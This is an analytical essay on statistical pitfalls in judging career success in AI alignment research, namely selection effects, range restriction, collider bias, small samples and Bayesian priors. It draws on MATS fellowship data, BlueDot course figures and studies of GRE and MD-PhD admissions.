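Suppose a reader thinks the success rate among people who try independent research is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Suppose also that 500 people have tried, and that a writer looks for one who succeeded and tells that person's story. If the true rate is 10%, there is almost certainly someone to write about. If it is 1%, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The story is therefore only about 1.007 times as likely at the higher rate, so the reader's confidence in that rate should rise from 50% to 50.2%.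 If true, the story does rule out the possibility that independent research never works.

The story would be much stronger evidence if the reader had picked one of the 500 at random and that person had succeeded. The ratio would then be 10% divided by 1%, or 10, and confidence in the higher rate should rise to 91%. The story would also be stronger evidence if only 20 people had tried. The probability of at least one success would then be 88% at the higher rate and 18% at the lower one, so even a story that a writer had gone looking for would have a ratio of almost 5.

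Few people can sample researchers at random, but many knew someone in the field before anyone could tell whether that person would succeed. That person's success is much better evidence than a famous researcher's, though friends are not a random sample either. Their failure would be weak evidence, because most people fail whether the success rate is 10% or 1%. The chance of failure is 90% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one, so one failure should lower confidence in the higher rate only from 50% to 48%.

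The same reasoning can test Chan's view that people read too much into rejections. Suppose that 15% of applicants could do strong work, and that a programme accepts 20% of these and 3% of the rest, which gives roughly MATS's overall rate of one offer for every eighteen applicants. The programme then rejects 80% of the strong applicants and 97% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of a rejection is 0.82. One rejection therefore lowers an applicant's chance of being strong from 15% to about 13%, which is little reason to give up. Five rejections from programmes that judged independently would lower it to about 6%, though the real fall would probably be smaller, because reviewers at different programmes see much the same CV.

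## Selection into the field: range restriction and collider bias

Studies of who does well in alignment research rarely include the applicants whom programmes rejected. Without data on those applicants, a programme could follow every fellow's career for ten years and still conclude that a trait is useless when it was a good reason to admit the fellows.

### The filters before anyone collects data

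Researchers who appear in a study of the field have already become interested in the problem, applied to a programme, won a place and usually found a job or grant. Each step removes some kinds of people more than others.

MATS made one offer for every eighteen applicants in its summer 2026 round. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications, and roughly the top 600 applicants applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. About 63 of those who got no offer joined a waiting list. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Recent fellows have therefore probably passed a much stricter filter than the alumni who answered the 2024 survey.

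Introductory courses select people too. For one of its online AI safety courses, BlueDot Impact accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of the course through LessWrong, but only 14% of those who came from its LinkedIn advertisements, according to Jones (2024) in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*.

Personal contacts matter in hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers from scratch.

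### How selection weakens a correlation

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when a study covers only people within a narrow band of a trait. Suppose that programming skill has a correlation of 0.50 with later success among all applicants, and that a programme admits only the top 5% on this skill. The standard formula for the correlation among those admitted, r', is:

r' = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

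Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of the trait among those admitted, divided by its spread among all applicants. If the trait follows a bell curve, u is about 0.37 for the top 5%, so:

r' = (0.37 × 0.50) / √(1 − 0.25 + 0.37² × 0.25) ≈ 0.21

A correlation of 0.50 means that programming skill accounts for 25% of the variation in success (0.50 squared), and other things, such as supervision and luck, account for 75%. Selection removes most of the variation in programming skill but none of the variation due to other things. If the total variation in success was 100 units before selection, the part due to programming skill falls from 25 units to about 3.5, and the other 75 remain. Programming skill then accounts for only 4.4% of the remaining variation, a correlation of 0.21.

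An extra point of the skill still brings the same expected gain as before. The selection worked very well, because the average person admitted would do better than about 85% of all applicants. But an analyst with data only on fellows might see that the skill explained about 4% of success and advise the programme to ignore it. If the programme did so without an equally good criterion to replace it, the next cohort would be much weaker.

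The formula assumes that each extra point of skill helps equally at every level. If researchers need only basic programming, more skill makes no difference among fellows, and the programme should set a pass mark instead of ranking people by score. Data on fellows alone cannot show whether a pass mark is needed, or where to set it, because no fellow programs poorly.

### How selection can reverse a relationship

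Collider bias is a false association between two traits that appears when we look only at people whose selection depended on both. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have a credential, such as a PhD, and half are skilled researchers. The two traits are independent, so each combination has 250 people. A programme admits everyone with at least one of the traits.

| | Skilled | Not skilled | Share who are skilled |
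|---|---|---|---|
| All with a credential | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| All without a credential | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Admitted with a credential | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Admitted without a credential | 250 | 0 | 100% |

Among the 750 people admitted, everyone without a credential is skilled, compared with only half of those with one. Credentials would therefore look harmful in a study of this group, although they make no difference among the full 1,000. This happens because people without a credential could get in only if they were skilled, so the 250 with neither a credential nor skill are missing.

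Most selectors add up an applicant's merits instead of admitting anyone who has at least one, but this has the same effect. Suppose two merits are independent and follow bell curves, and a programme admits everyone whose total is above average. Among those admitted, the merits have a correlation of −0.47. Stricter selection makes the bias worse. If the programme admitted only the top 5%, the correlation would be about −0.76.

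Someone who works in alignment might notice that colleagues without a doctorate are unusually able. This could be true without being a reason to skip a doctorate, because employers may have hired people without one only if they were unusually able.

### Unequal bars

Selectors may also ask more of one background than of another. In this invented example, a programme has 100 applicants from computer science and 100 from philosophy:

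| | Applicants | Would succeed if admitted | Admitted | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 100 | 40 | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Philosophy | 100 | 20 | 20 | 12 (60%) |

The computer scientists who applied were twice as likely as the philosophers to be capable of succeeding, but the two groups did equally well after admission because selectors were stricter with the philosophers. An analyst who saw only the last column might conclude that discipline is irrelevant. If 40 of the philosophers had also been capable of succeeding, equally strict selectors might have included 16 of them among the 20 philosophers they admitted. Admitted philosophers would then have an 80% success rate, and philosophy would look like an advantage.

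MATS used a rule of this kind to score applicants in its summer 2026 round. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, part of MATS's working analysis of May 2026, describes the overall score for applicants for empirical research. Research skills made up half of that score, and MATS multiplied the research-skills score by 1.0 for people whose experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 for adjacent experience and by 0.60 for distant experience. An applicant with distant experience therefore needed a research-skills score two thirds higher to get the same credit as someone with direct experience.

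This may well be a sensible rule. But MATS required more of fellows with distant experience, so if they earn the same ratings as the others, that will not show that relevant experience is unimportant. Similarly, if the strangers an employer like Altair hires do as well as the people he already knew, the extra vetting may be the reason.

BlueDot's figures provide a real example. Jones reports that BlueDot accepted only 15% of applicants who had heard of the course from Rational Animations, which makes videos. Yet 45% of those accepted were highly engaged, the most from any source, and only 9% dropped out, compared with 17% of all participants. Judged only by the people accepted from it, Rational Animations was an excellent source of applicants, but Jones, who had seen all the applications, considered it below average. A low acceptance rate doesn't guarantee this result, since a third of the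 few people accepted from LinkedIn advertisements dropped out.

Unequal bars can also make a finding more convincing. BlueDot set a very high bar for high school students and tried to pick committed ones. The students it picked still attended only 4.5 sessions on average, compared with 7.6 for professionals. With an equal bar, the gap would probably have been wider.

### The GRE dispute in physics

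Physicists have argued about these problems in print. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is a set of standardised tests for applicants to graduate school, covering general quantitative and verbal skills and, separately, subjects such as physics. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, analysed the records of 3,962 students who entered 24 American doctoral programmes between 2000 and 2010. They used undergraduate grades, GRE scores, programme rank and demographic data to try to predict who finished.

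Miller and colleagues ran the analysis on all students, on American students, and on American women and men separately. Grades predicted completion in all four groups, the quantitative test in two, and the verbal and physics tests in none. Among American students, those at the 90th percentile on the physics test had only a 7% higher probability of finishing than those at the 10th. They concluded that committees rely too much on these tests, which also exclude underrepresented groups. For example, many programmes publish a minimum physics score of around 700, and women were 20% of American test takers but 11% of those who scored above 700.

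The tests could exclude women and still predict completion. Their predictive power is hard to judge because the data covered only admitted students. Miller and colleagues thought range restriction was unlikely to matter, because the programmes they studied varied in selectivity and the students' scores covered the full range for physics majors. Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, disagreed and argued that their analysis also had collider-like bias and several other statistical errors.

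*Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria"* (2020), by the original team of Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, gives figures that help settle the first point. On the quantitative test, the middle half of all test takers who planned to study physics ranged from the 69th to the 91st percentile, a span of 22 points. The middle half of the students in the study ranged from the 81st to the 91st, a span of 10. The response describes the students' span as about two thirds of the test takers', but on these figures it is less than half. If that ratio is a rough guide to u, a correlation of 0.30 among test takers would fall to about 0.14 among students. On the physics test, the span was 49 points for test takers and 43 for students, so range restriction can explain little of that test's weak result.

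Collider bias is the more serious objection for the physics test. Miller and colleagues controlled for programme rank by dividing programmes into three tiers, so they compared students with others in the same tier. A student can get into a top programme through high scores or through strengths missing from the data, such as research experience or strong references. Students with low scores in a given tier will therefore tend to have more of these other strengths, which may help them to finish. If so, the comparison makes the test look less useful than it is. *The usefulness of GRE scores*, a letter by Small (2020), also states that the study "does not demonstrate that GRE scores lack predictive power" and includes a model in which more desirable programmes attract students who are more likely to succeed.

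Miller and colleagues responded with a model that left out the tiers. The estimated effect of the physics test hardly changed, and they took this as evidence against collider bias. However, the new model measured each student's score relative to their programme's average. It still compared students admitted to the same programme, so it could not remove bias caused by the admissions process.

The estimate also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.06), but this doesn't show that there was no effect. Under the new model, a man who scored 40 percentile points below his programme's average had about a 76% chance of finishing, compared with 83% for a man 40 points above it. The uncertainty range for this difference runs from roughly zero to about twice the estimate.

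The response contains other evidence that the tests are of some use. Miller and colleagues compared models on a scale that rewards good fit and penalises complexity, and treated differences of 2 or less as negligible. For all students together, a model with grades but no GRE scores was worse than the original model by 7.6. For American women, though, this model was the best. The data are compatible with a modest relationship between test scores and completion among all applicants, and they cannot rule out a stronger one.

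Other studies of the GRE have the same weakness. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* criticises one in which men who left their science doctorates averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative section, while those who finished averaged 723. Almost nobody at these selective universities had a low score, so the study could not show how low scorers would have done.

A programme that ignores the scores when it admits people avoids this problem. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) examined such a programme at Vanderbilt University for biomedical students from underrepresented groups. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile and had no association with later academic success. This is the best evidence against the GRE among these studies, but the sample was very small, at 28 students according to *Performance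 measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*. Even if the correlation in that sample were exactly zero, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.37.

### Admissions to MD-PhD programmes

A larger and more recent study, *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025), analysed data on 4,659 graduates of 80 American programmes that train doctors to do research, and more detailed data on 593 people who had entered programmes at two universities. It tested whether college grades, medical school admission test scores, the length of any gap after college and demographic data predicted how long people took to graduate, whether they dropped out, where they later worked and how much research they did. None of the measures predicted any of these outcomes, alone or in combination, even when the study compared the top and bottom fifths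 on grades or test scores.

In the main analyses, the models failed to predict outcomes by the standard Brass and colleagues had set, which was ranking a person with a good outcome above one with a bad outcome at least 70% of the time. A weaker relationship could still exist. Graduates who went on to workplaces suited to research had different average test scores from those who did not, but the two groups overlapped so much that the scores were little help in judging an individual.

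Everyone in the study had been admitted, which Brass and colleagues list as a limitation. About 1,800 people apply to these programmes each year and 700 (39%) enrol. If programmes took the top 39% on one trait, a correlation of 0.50 among applicants would fall to about 0.30 among those enrolled. That is a much smaller drop than under MATS's acceptance rate, so range restriction alone probably does not explain the results. At the two universities, the admissions committees' own overall scores did not help predict outcomes either. Brass and colleagues suggest that these scores may have varied too little among accepted applicants.

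They also argue that the measures fail "over a broad range", since some graduates had entered with low grades, the lowest average being 2.09 out of 4. But a committee that admits someone with such grades has presumably seen something impressive elsewhere in the application. The success of these students therefore does not show how a typical applicant with the same grades would do, and is weak support for the suggestion that programmes should rely less on grades.

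Brass and colleagues also cite figures for medical students in general. Of those with fairly low grades and test scores, 93% graduated within five years, compared with 97% of those with very high ones. They conclude that the admission test works like a pass mark, above which higher scores make little difference. This interpretation is reasonable and would justify admitting more people just above the mark. But medical schools had chosen these students from among many low scorers, so the 93% figure may be too optimistic for those they turned down.

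BlueDot had a similar result with its alignment course. Of the applicants it had rated "strong yes", 14% later submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of other participants. BlueDot had accepted these other participants too, mostly with a "weak yes" or "neutral" rating. The figures therefore show that BlueDot could not rank good applicants reliably, but not that it would have done as well by accepting people at random. Jones offers another explanation, that the strongest participants were often too busy to do a project. He also checked on a few rejected applicants and thought that BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

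### MATS's coding test

The most detailed evidence from alignment itself comes from the unsigned working analysis of selection at MATS, a collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. Technical notes in it, including one that a problem had been "Saved to project memory", suggest that someone used an AI tool to help produce it. MATS does not seem to have published a signed version, so it's unclear whether the organisation endorses the conclusions. The figures are useful as an illustration, but no decision should depend on them alone.

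MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, in which applicants took the same commercial coding test.

| Cohort | Applicants with a test score | Admitted | Admitted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 499 | 60 | 71% of the time | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 894 | 72 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
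| Ninth | 924 | 117 | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

The fourth column shows AUC, a measure on which guessing would score 50%. The test predicted who got in, but not which fellows their mentors rated highly. The analysis calls this a robust finding and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight in selection.

Range restriction would produce a result like this, but selection probably did not narrow the range of test scores severely. If MATS had admitted people on the coding test alone, every admitted applicant would have outscored every rejected one. The actual chance of an admitted applicant outscoring a rejected one was 70% (the AUC), so the test can have been only one of many influences on admission. About 8% of applicants to the eighth cohort got in. At that rate, an AUC of 70% implies a correlation of about 0.36 between the test and the overall judgement on which MATS admitted people,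 assuming that both follow a bell curve. The spread of test scores among fellows would then be about 94% of the spread among applicants, which on its own would reduce a correlation of 0.50 only to about 0.48.

Collider bias could have done much more. A weak programmer who got into MATS must usually have been strong in some other way, and mentors may have valued that other strength. How far this lowers the correlation depends on three numbers: the share of the variation in overall judgement that selection removes, the correlation of the test with that judgement, and the correlation of the judgement with later performance. Selection subtracts their product from the relationship between the test and performance. For the top 8%, the first number is about 0.84. If the judgement has a correlation of 0.50 with performance, the product is:

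0.84 × 0.36 × 0.50 ≈ 0.15

A test that had a correlation of 0.15 with performance among all applicants would then have none among the fellows. With the ninth cohort's figures, the correlation among applicants would be about 0.22 instead. The coding test could therefore be a modest predictor among applicants and still produce MATS's results. It could hardly be a strong predictor unless the rest of the selection process predicted performance extremely well.

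Mentors also rated fellows on four qualities, and these ratings are consistent with collider bias. The test's correlation with ratings of domain skill was close to zero in all three cohorts (−0.06, −0.12 and +0.08), but its correlation with ratings of mission alignment was negative each time (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This pattern could arise because MATS accepted weaker programmers when they were especially committed to AI safety, or because strong programmers are less committed among applicants in general. MATS could check the second explanation, because it asked all its applicants about their engagement with AI safety.

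The analysis counted applicants who had cheated on the test as scoring zero, which probably makes the test look better at predicting admission than honest scores would. Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of success, and with only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, a weak relationship would be hard to detect. Research groups also differ in how much they value software engineering, so combining them could hide a benefit in the groups where coding matters most.

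In the summer 2026 round, the overall score that MATS gave to applicants for empirical research ranked an applicant whom mentors wanted above one they didn't 82% of the time in the whole pool, but only 68% of the time among those who reached the final stage. Part of this difference arises because MATS used the score to decide who reached that stage. The summary of the analysis mentions "severe range restriction" as a problem when discussing the lack of correlation between the overall score and a take-home test, but does not give the same warning about the coding test.

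MATS may still have good reason to drop the test, which takes applicants' time and seems to add almost nothing to the other information MATS has about them. Among finalists in the summer 2026 round, adding a newer version of the test to the overall score improved the prediction of whom mentors would rank by only about one percentage point, and the true improvement could be zero. But the test could be redundant even if programming ability matters for success in alignment research. If MATS stopped checking for that ability altogether, it might admit weaker programmers than any it has rated so far.

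### When corrections overshoot

Analysts can reverse the range restriction formula to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those admitted. The estimate depends heavily on u, the trait's standard deviation among those admitted divided by its standard deviation among all applicants. An observed correlation of 0.21 becomes 0.50 if u is 0.37, but only 0.26 if u is 0.80. Analysts who assume that a programme selected strictly on a trait it hardly considered will therefore greatly exaggerate the trait's importance.

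*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens, 2022) argues that hiring research had made this mistake for decades. Many studies tested current employees who had been hired without the test. Selection had usually narrowed the range of their scores only slightly, but reviewers applied the large corrections that suit strict selection. With more cautious corrections, the estimated correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

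It would therefore be wrong to dismiss every weak result from a selective programme as range restriction. A critic who does so should be able to show that the range was narrow. The published figures show this for the quantitative GRE but not for the physics test.

The standard correction for range restriction strengthens a correlation without changing its sign, so it would make the eighth cohort's −0.18 for MATS's coding test slightly more negative. To find out whether the test predicts good research among applicants, an analyst would have to account for everything else that selectors considered, or find out how the rejected applicants did.

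## Small samples and rare successes

Following up rejected applicants would remove a bias, but even an unbiased sample can be misleading if it is small. Alignment research is a small field, so narrowing a question to one kind of degree soon leaves only a dozen people to study. In groups of that size, chance alone can make a background look much better or worse than it is.

### The size of the field

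The best public estimate, from September 2025, is that 68 organisations have about 620 full-time equivalents working in technical AI safety research. This figure includes areas outside alignment, such as security. But it leaves out people whose employers don't describe themselves as safety organisations, including many academics, and it includes only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

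Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) reports a much higher figure for the large companies. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working on safety at those three companies and xAI. Its broad count included fellows on temporary contracts and people who work on security or users' mental health. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still called the figure too low, but declined to provide their own. Replacing the 85 with 373 would raise the total to about 900. A reasonable guess for technical safety research is therefore between 600 and 1,000 people, and fewer for alignment in the strict sense.

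Each further question divides these people into smaller groups. The 2025 estimate includes only eight people at active organisations that specialise in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent's goals, beliefs and decisions relate. In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, about 14 of the 72 respondents (20%) had a PhD. If these 14 were split evenly among four disciplines, each would have three or four people, and one different outcome in a group of four would change its success rate by 25 percentage points.

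### What 14 people can show

MATS has not published how the 14 PhD holders fared, so suppose that 11 of them (79%) succeeded. Another 14 people with the same chances could easily have done better or worse. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One version that works well for small groups is the Wilson interval. It includes every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors (the typical size of a chance error) of the observed rate:

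|11/14 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/14)

If 11 out of 14 people succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 52% to 92%. With four times as many people and the same proportion of successes (44 out of 56), the interval would still run from 66% to 87%, about half as wide.

Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If 11 of the 14 PhD holders (79%) were doing alignment work, then so were about 45 of the 58 other respondents (78%), and the two groups would look almost identical. The 95% interval for the difference would run from 27 points in favour of the others to 19 points in favour of the PhD holders. This interval accounts only for chance, and the alumni who did not answer add further uncertainty.

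Before collecting data, an analyst can work out how many people a comparison needs. Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To tell a success rate of 60% from one of 75%, the number needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 149

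Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, 0.84 to 80% power, and 0.15 is the gap between the rates. If one group is four times as large as the other, as in the MATS survey, the study needs roughly 85 to 100 PhD holders and 345 to 400 others. That total is close to the 446 fellows MATS had counted by the end of 2025, and all of them would have to reply.

If the true gap is 15 points, a study of 14 PhD holders and 58 others has about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference. The observed gap would have to be at least about 26 points to be significant, so a small study that does find a significant difference between backgrounds is likely to overestimate it.

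Comparing backgrounds requires far larger groups when success is rare. Suppose people with one background have a 1% chance of making a major research contribution and people with another have a 3% chance. An analyst would need about 760 people in each group to detect this difference reliably, which is more than the field could supply. A run of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 14 people tried a route and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be 19%, because a rate that high would produce no successes in 14 attempts about 5% of the time.

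### Good fits produced by chance

Analysts often try to learn more from a small group by considering several traits at once. A regression finds the combination of traits, or predictors, that best fits an outcome, and R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that this combination accounts for. Adding a predictor never lowers R², and even a column of random numbers usually raises it, because the numbers will partly match the outcome by chance. With n people and k predictors unrelated to the outcome, the average R² is k/(n − 1), so ten random predictors would on average account for half of the variation among 21 people.

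The working analysis of selection at MATS used regressions to relate application data to the ratings mentors later gave fellows. For the seventh cohort, it lists five predictors: the coding test score, the level of education, and separate counts of the skills on the applicant's CV that a language model had classed as familiar, applied and expert. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, it adds human reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

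MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, a related part of the analysis, tested the skill counts and the reviewers' scores separately on the fellows who had both. The last column of this table shows the R² to expect if none of the predictors were related to the ratings.

| Cohort | Predictors | Fellows | R² | R² expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 5: test, education, skill counts | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
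| Eighth | 9: the same and reviewers' scores | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Ninth | 9: the same and reviewers' scores | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Eighth | 3: skill counts only | 86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Ninth | 3: skill counts only | 59 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Eighth | 4: reviewers' scores only | 86 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Ninth | 4: reviewers' scores only | 59 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The seventh cohort's result is no better than chance would produce. In the eighth cohort, nine unrelated predictors would produce an R² as high as 0.34 only about three times in 1,000, so at least some of the predictors are probably related to the ratings. The ninth cohort's result is less convincing, because chance would produce one as high about one time in ten. The standard adjustment for the number of predictors reduces the three R² values to about 0, 0.23 and 0.12.

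The lower rows suggest that most of the predictive information came from the human reviewers. Their scores did about three times as well as chance in both cohorts, while the skill counts barely beat chance. MATS also found that the reviewers' scores predicted better, but cautioned that its newer process turns the counts into fuller scores, which it had not calculated for these older cohorts.

These regressions provide almost no evidence about degrees. Education was one of five or nine predictors, and MATS did not calculate confidence intervals for individual predictors because the groups were too small. All the fellows had also passed the selection process, which distorts the results.

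Testing more predictors produces more false leads. If nine predictors unrelated to the outcome each have an independent 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 37% chance that at least one will. MATS did not correct for the number of tests across the collection's 31 analyses, and relied instead on whether a finding recurs in several cohorts. This safeguard is sensible but limited here, because the reviewers' scores exist for only two of the three cohorts in the regressions.

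The results for later publications are even weaker. MATS's models had AUCs between 72% and 78%, but the groups were very small. The 95% interval runs from 54% to 94% for the 26 fellows in the seventh cohort and from 56% to 97% for the 21 in the eighth. All four cohorts' intervals lie above 50%, the score for guessing, which might suggest that applications predict publication.

However, guessing gives an AUC of 50% only when a model ranks people whose data were not used to fit it, and MATS did not test its models that way. For the ninth cohort's model, MATS counted 13 of 87 fellows as published, one more than in its separate table of publication rates. Nine random predictors fitted to a group like this would reach an AUC of about 75%, which is what the actual model scored. For the other three cohorts, a similar rough calculation gives chance scores between 70% and 90%. If the models used all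 the predictors that the analysis lists, their scores are no evidence that application data predict publication, though a real connection may still exist.

### When a few people produce most of the value

A success rate counts every success equally. If a few researchers produce most of a field's value, the average value per person matters more, but it is much harder to estimate. Suppose that on each of two routes into the field, one person in 50 does work worth 100 units and everyone else does work worth 1. The true average is about 3 on both routes. An analyst who compares 14 people from each will usually find no exceptional researchers in either group. But 37% of the time, exactly one group will contain at least one exceptional researcher, and its average will be at least eight times the other's. The analyst could then make a persuasive but false case that one route is better.

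It is unclear whether alignment research is this unequal. One common argument that it is says success requires several things at once, such as skill, persistence and a good choice of topic, and that their effects multiply. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of each person's output follows a bell curve. But the share produced by the top 1% depends on the variance of that logarithm. According to figures in *how much does performance differ between people*, they produce only 2.2% of the total value if the variance is 0.1, and 9.5% if it is 1. With a variance of 4, they would produce about 37%. Nobody seems to have measured this variance for alignment research, so the argument leaves open how much the top few matter.

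The direct evidence consists mostly of individual cases. One respondent told MATS in the 2024 survey that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the programme. Apollo had about 19 staff by 2025. If success were measured by the number of alignment jobs that alumni held or created, the 56 respondents doing alignment work would account for 56 jobs, and Apollo could add up to 19 more. The total would depend heavily on whether one person had answered the survey. Crediting one person with a whole organisation is too generous, but any smaller credit would be hard to justify precisely.

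Citations may be concentrated too. MATS recorded a median of one paper and an average of about 42 citations for 26 fellows whose last programme was the main phase of the fifth cohort. If that average covers all 26, their citations total about 1,080, and one paper with 500 would account for nearly half. MATS does not report the median number of citations or the most cited papers, so it is unclear whether one or two people produced most of the total.

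An analyst who suspects such concentration can recalculate each average without its most successful person. If the ranking of two backgrounds reverses, the original ranking depended on the people removed. The new averages are not better estimates, though, because rare successes may be what a funder hopes to pay for.

### Pooling years in a changing field

Pooling several years of data gives a larger sample, but people who entered early and late may have joined quite different fields. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten major conferences by their titles and abstracts. The study is mainly about how little safety research deals with racial harm, but it also tracks the topics of safety papers from 2020 to 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over that period. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, fell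 from 56% of these papers to 33%, while a group of topics that includes attacks on models, safeguards and alignment training rose from 18% to 60%.

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers at these conferences in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers went from about six to about eight. Its share fell because the number of other safety papers grew. Silva marks the shares for years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable, and two fewer papers on agent foundations would have reduced the 2020 share to about 12%. The study also omits workshop papers, journal articles, preprints and work that appeared only on forums such as LessWrong. Even so, a newcomer in 2025 was entering a field with a very different mix of work. A doctorate in pure mathematics may have suited a fair share of the published research in 2020 but only a small share in 2025.

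Pooling can then create a difference between backgrounds that never existed in any year, as in this invented example:

| | Theorists who tried | Theorists who succeeded | Engineers who tried | Engineers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Recent years | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All years | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

If theorists and engineers had the same chance of success in each period, theorists could still look almost twice as successful overall because more of them entered when success was easier. Competition for places has become much tougher, so pooled data on alignment could easily contain this kind of error.

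Differences in how long people had to publish cause the same problem. Among fellows in MATS's publication records, 26 of 42 from the sixth cohort had published (62%), compared with 12 of 87 from the ninth (14%), but the sixth cohort had about two years and the ninth about six months. In a pooled analysis, any background more common in the sixth cohort would appear to help people publish. An analyst can avoid this by comparing people only within cohorts and then averaging the differences, or by counting only what each fellow published within six months. The first method still requires enough people with each background in each cohort, and the second ignores most of what the older cohorts did.

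AI systems are also changing the work itself. In Silva's study, two language models did the classification and a third checked samples of it. One of the human authors then labelled the cases on which the models disagreed, 131 labels in all. Claude Opus 5.5 also looked for related work and helped review code and experimental results. A few years earlier, research assistants would probably have done much of this. If AI systems take over tasks on which junior researchers used to prove themselves, skill at those tasks may predict success less well than it did for the MATS alumni of 2022, and a sense of which questions are worth asking may predict it better. That is speculation, but it is a reason to give older cohorts less weight than recent ones, even when the older data are more complete.

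### What a small sample can still tell

Fourteen people are enough to refute an extreme claim. If only 30% of PhD holders succeeded, 11 or more of the 14 would succeed in only about one in 4,000 samples. Finding 11 successes would therefore be strong evidence against the 30% figure, provided the 14 are a fair sample.

For less extreme questions, an analyst can combine a small sample with what was already known. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an estimate made before seeing the new data, with a weight that reflects how much the analyst trusts it. Suppose that earlier evidence suggests a success rate of 60%, and that the analyst gives it as much weight as data on 20 people. The prior then counts as 12 successes out of 20, and the 11 out of 14 are added to it:

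(12 + 11) / (20 + 14) = 23/34 ≈ 68%

The combined estimate falls between the prior's 60% and the sample's 79%. Its plausible range is about 51% to 82%, narrower than the 52% to 92% from the sample alone, but how much of an improvement this is depends on how accurate the prior is.

If success means publishing, the prior could come from the sixth MATS cohort, where 62% of fellows had published after about two years. The analyst might count those 42 fellows as only 20 because they had different mentors and worked on different topics. The survey's figure of 78% doing alignment work would be a poor prior because the respondents include the 14 PhD holders, who would be counted twice.

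Others could reasonably choose a different starting rate or weight. A critic who thinks that a selective fellowship's records overstate how often ordinary newcomers succeed might start from 20% instead of 60%. With the same weight of 20 people, the estimate would be 44%. Someone who believes that the field has changed too much for old data to be relevant might keep the 60% but give it the weight of only two people, for an estimate of 76%. A funder with long experience of similar programmes might give the 60% a weight of 200 people, for an estimate of 61%.

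People with unusual backgrounds have a particular reason to object to a prior, because it affects the smallest groups most. If three philosophers entered the field and all three succeeded, the prior of 60% worth 20 people would reduce their estimated success rate from 100% to 65%. Three people are too few to support an estimate of 100%, but they are also too few to correct a prior drawn mostly from computer scientists, which may be too high or too low for philosophers.

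An analyst can show how much the choice of prior matters by publishing the raw counts along with the results from several priors. With 11 successes out of 14, priors of 60% and 20%, each worth 20 people, give estimates 24 percentage points apart. With 110 successes out of 140, the same priors would give estimates of 76% and 71%, a gap of only 5 points.

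## Disputed measures of success

Even a large sample is of little use without a definition of a successful career. MATS reported that mentors who assessed 56 of its fellows in winter 2023–24 thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16% could found a new safety research organisation. These were forecasts rather than results, but they show how much one group's success rate can depend on the measure used.

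### What each measure captures

The table compares commonly used outcome measures. The last column is partly guesswork because nobody seems to have published these outcomes by background.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Backgrounds it probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job at a safety organisation | An employer's willingness to pay for the person's work | Independent and university research; how good the work turns out to be | Software engineers; people whom employers already know |
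| Conference or journal papers | Finished research that passed peer review | Private work inside companies; research of kinds that conferences rarely accept | Doctoral students, especially in machine learning |
| Citations | Other researchers' use of the work | Recent work; topics that few people study | People who entered early or work on popular topics |
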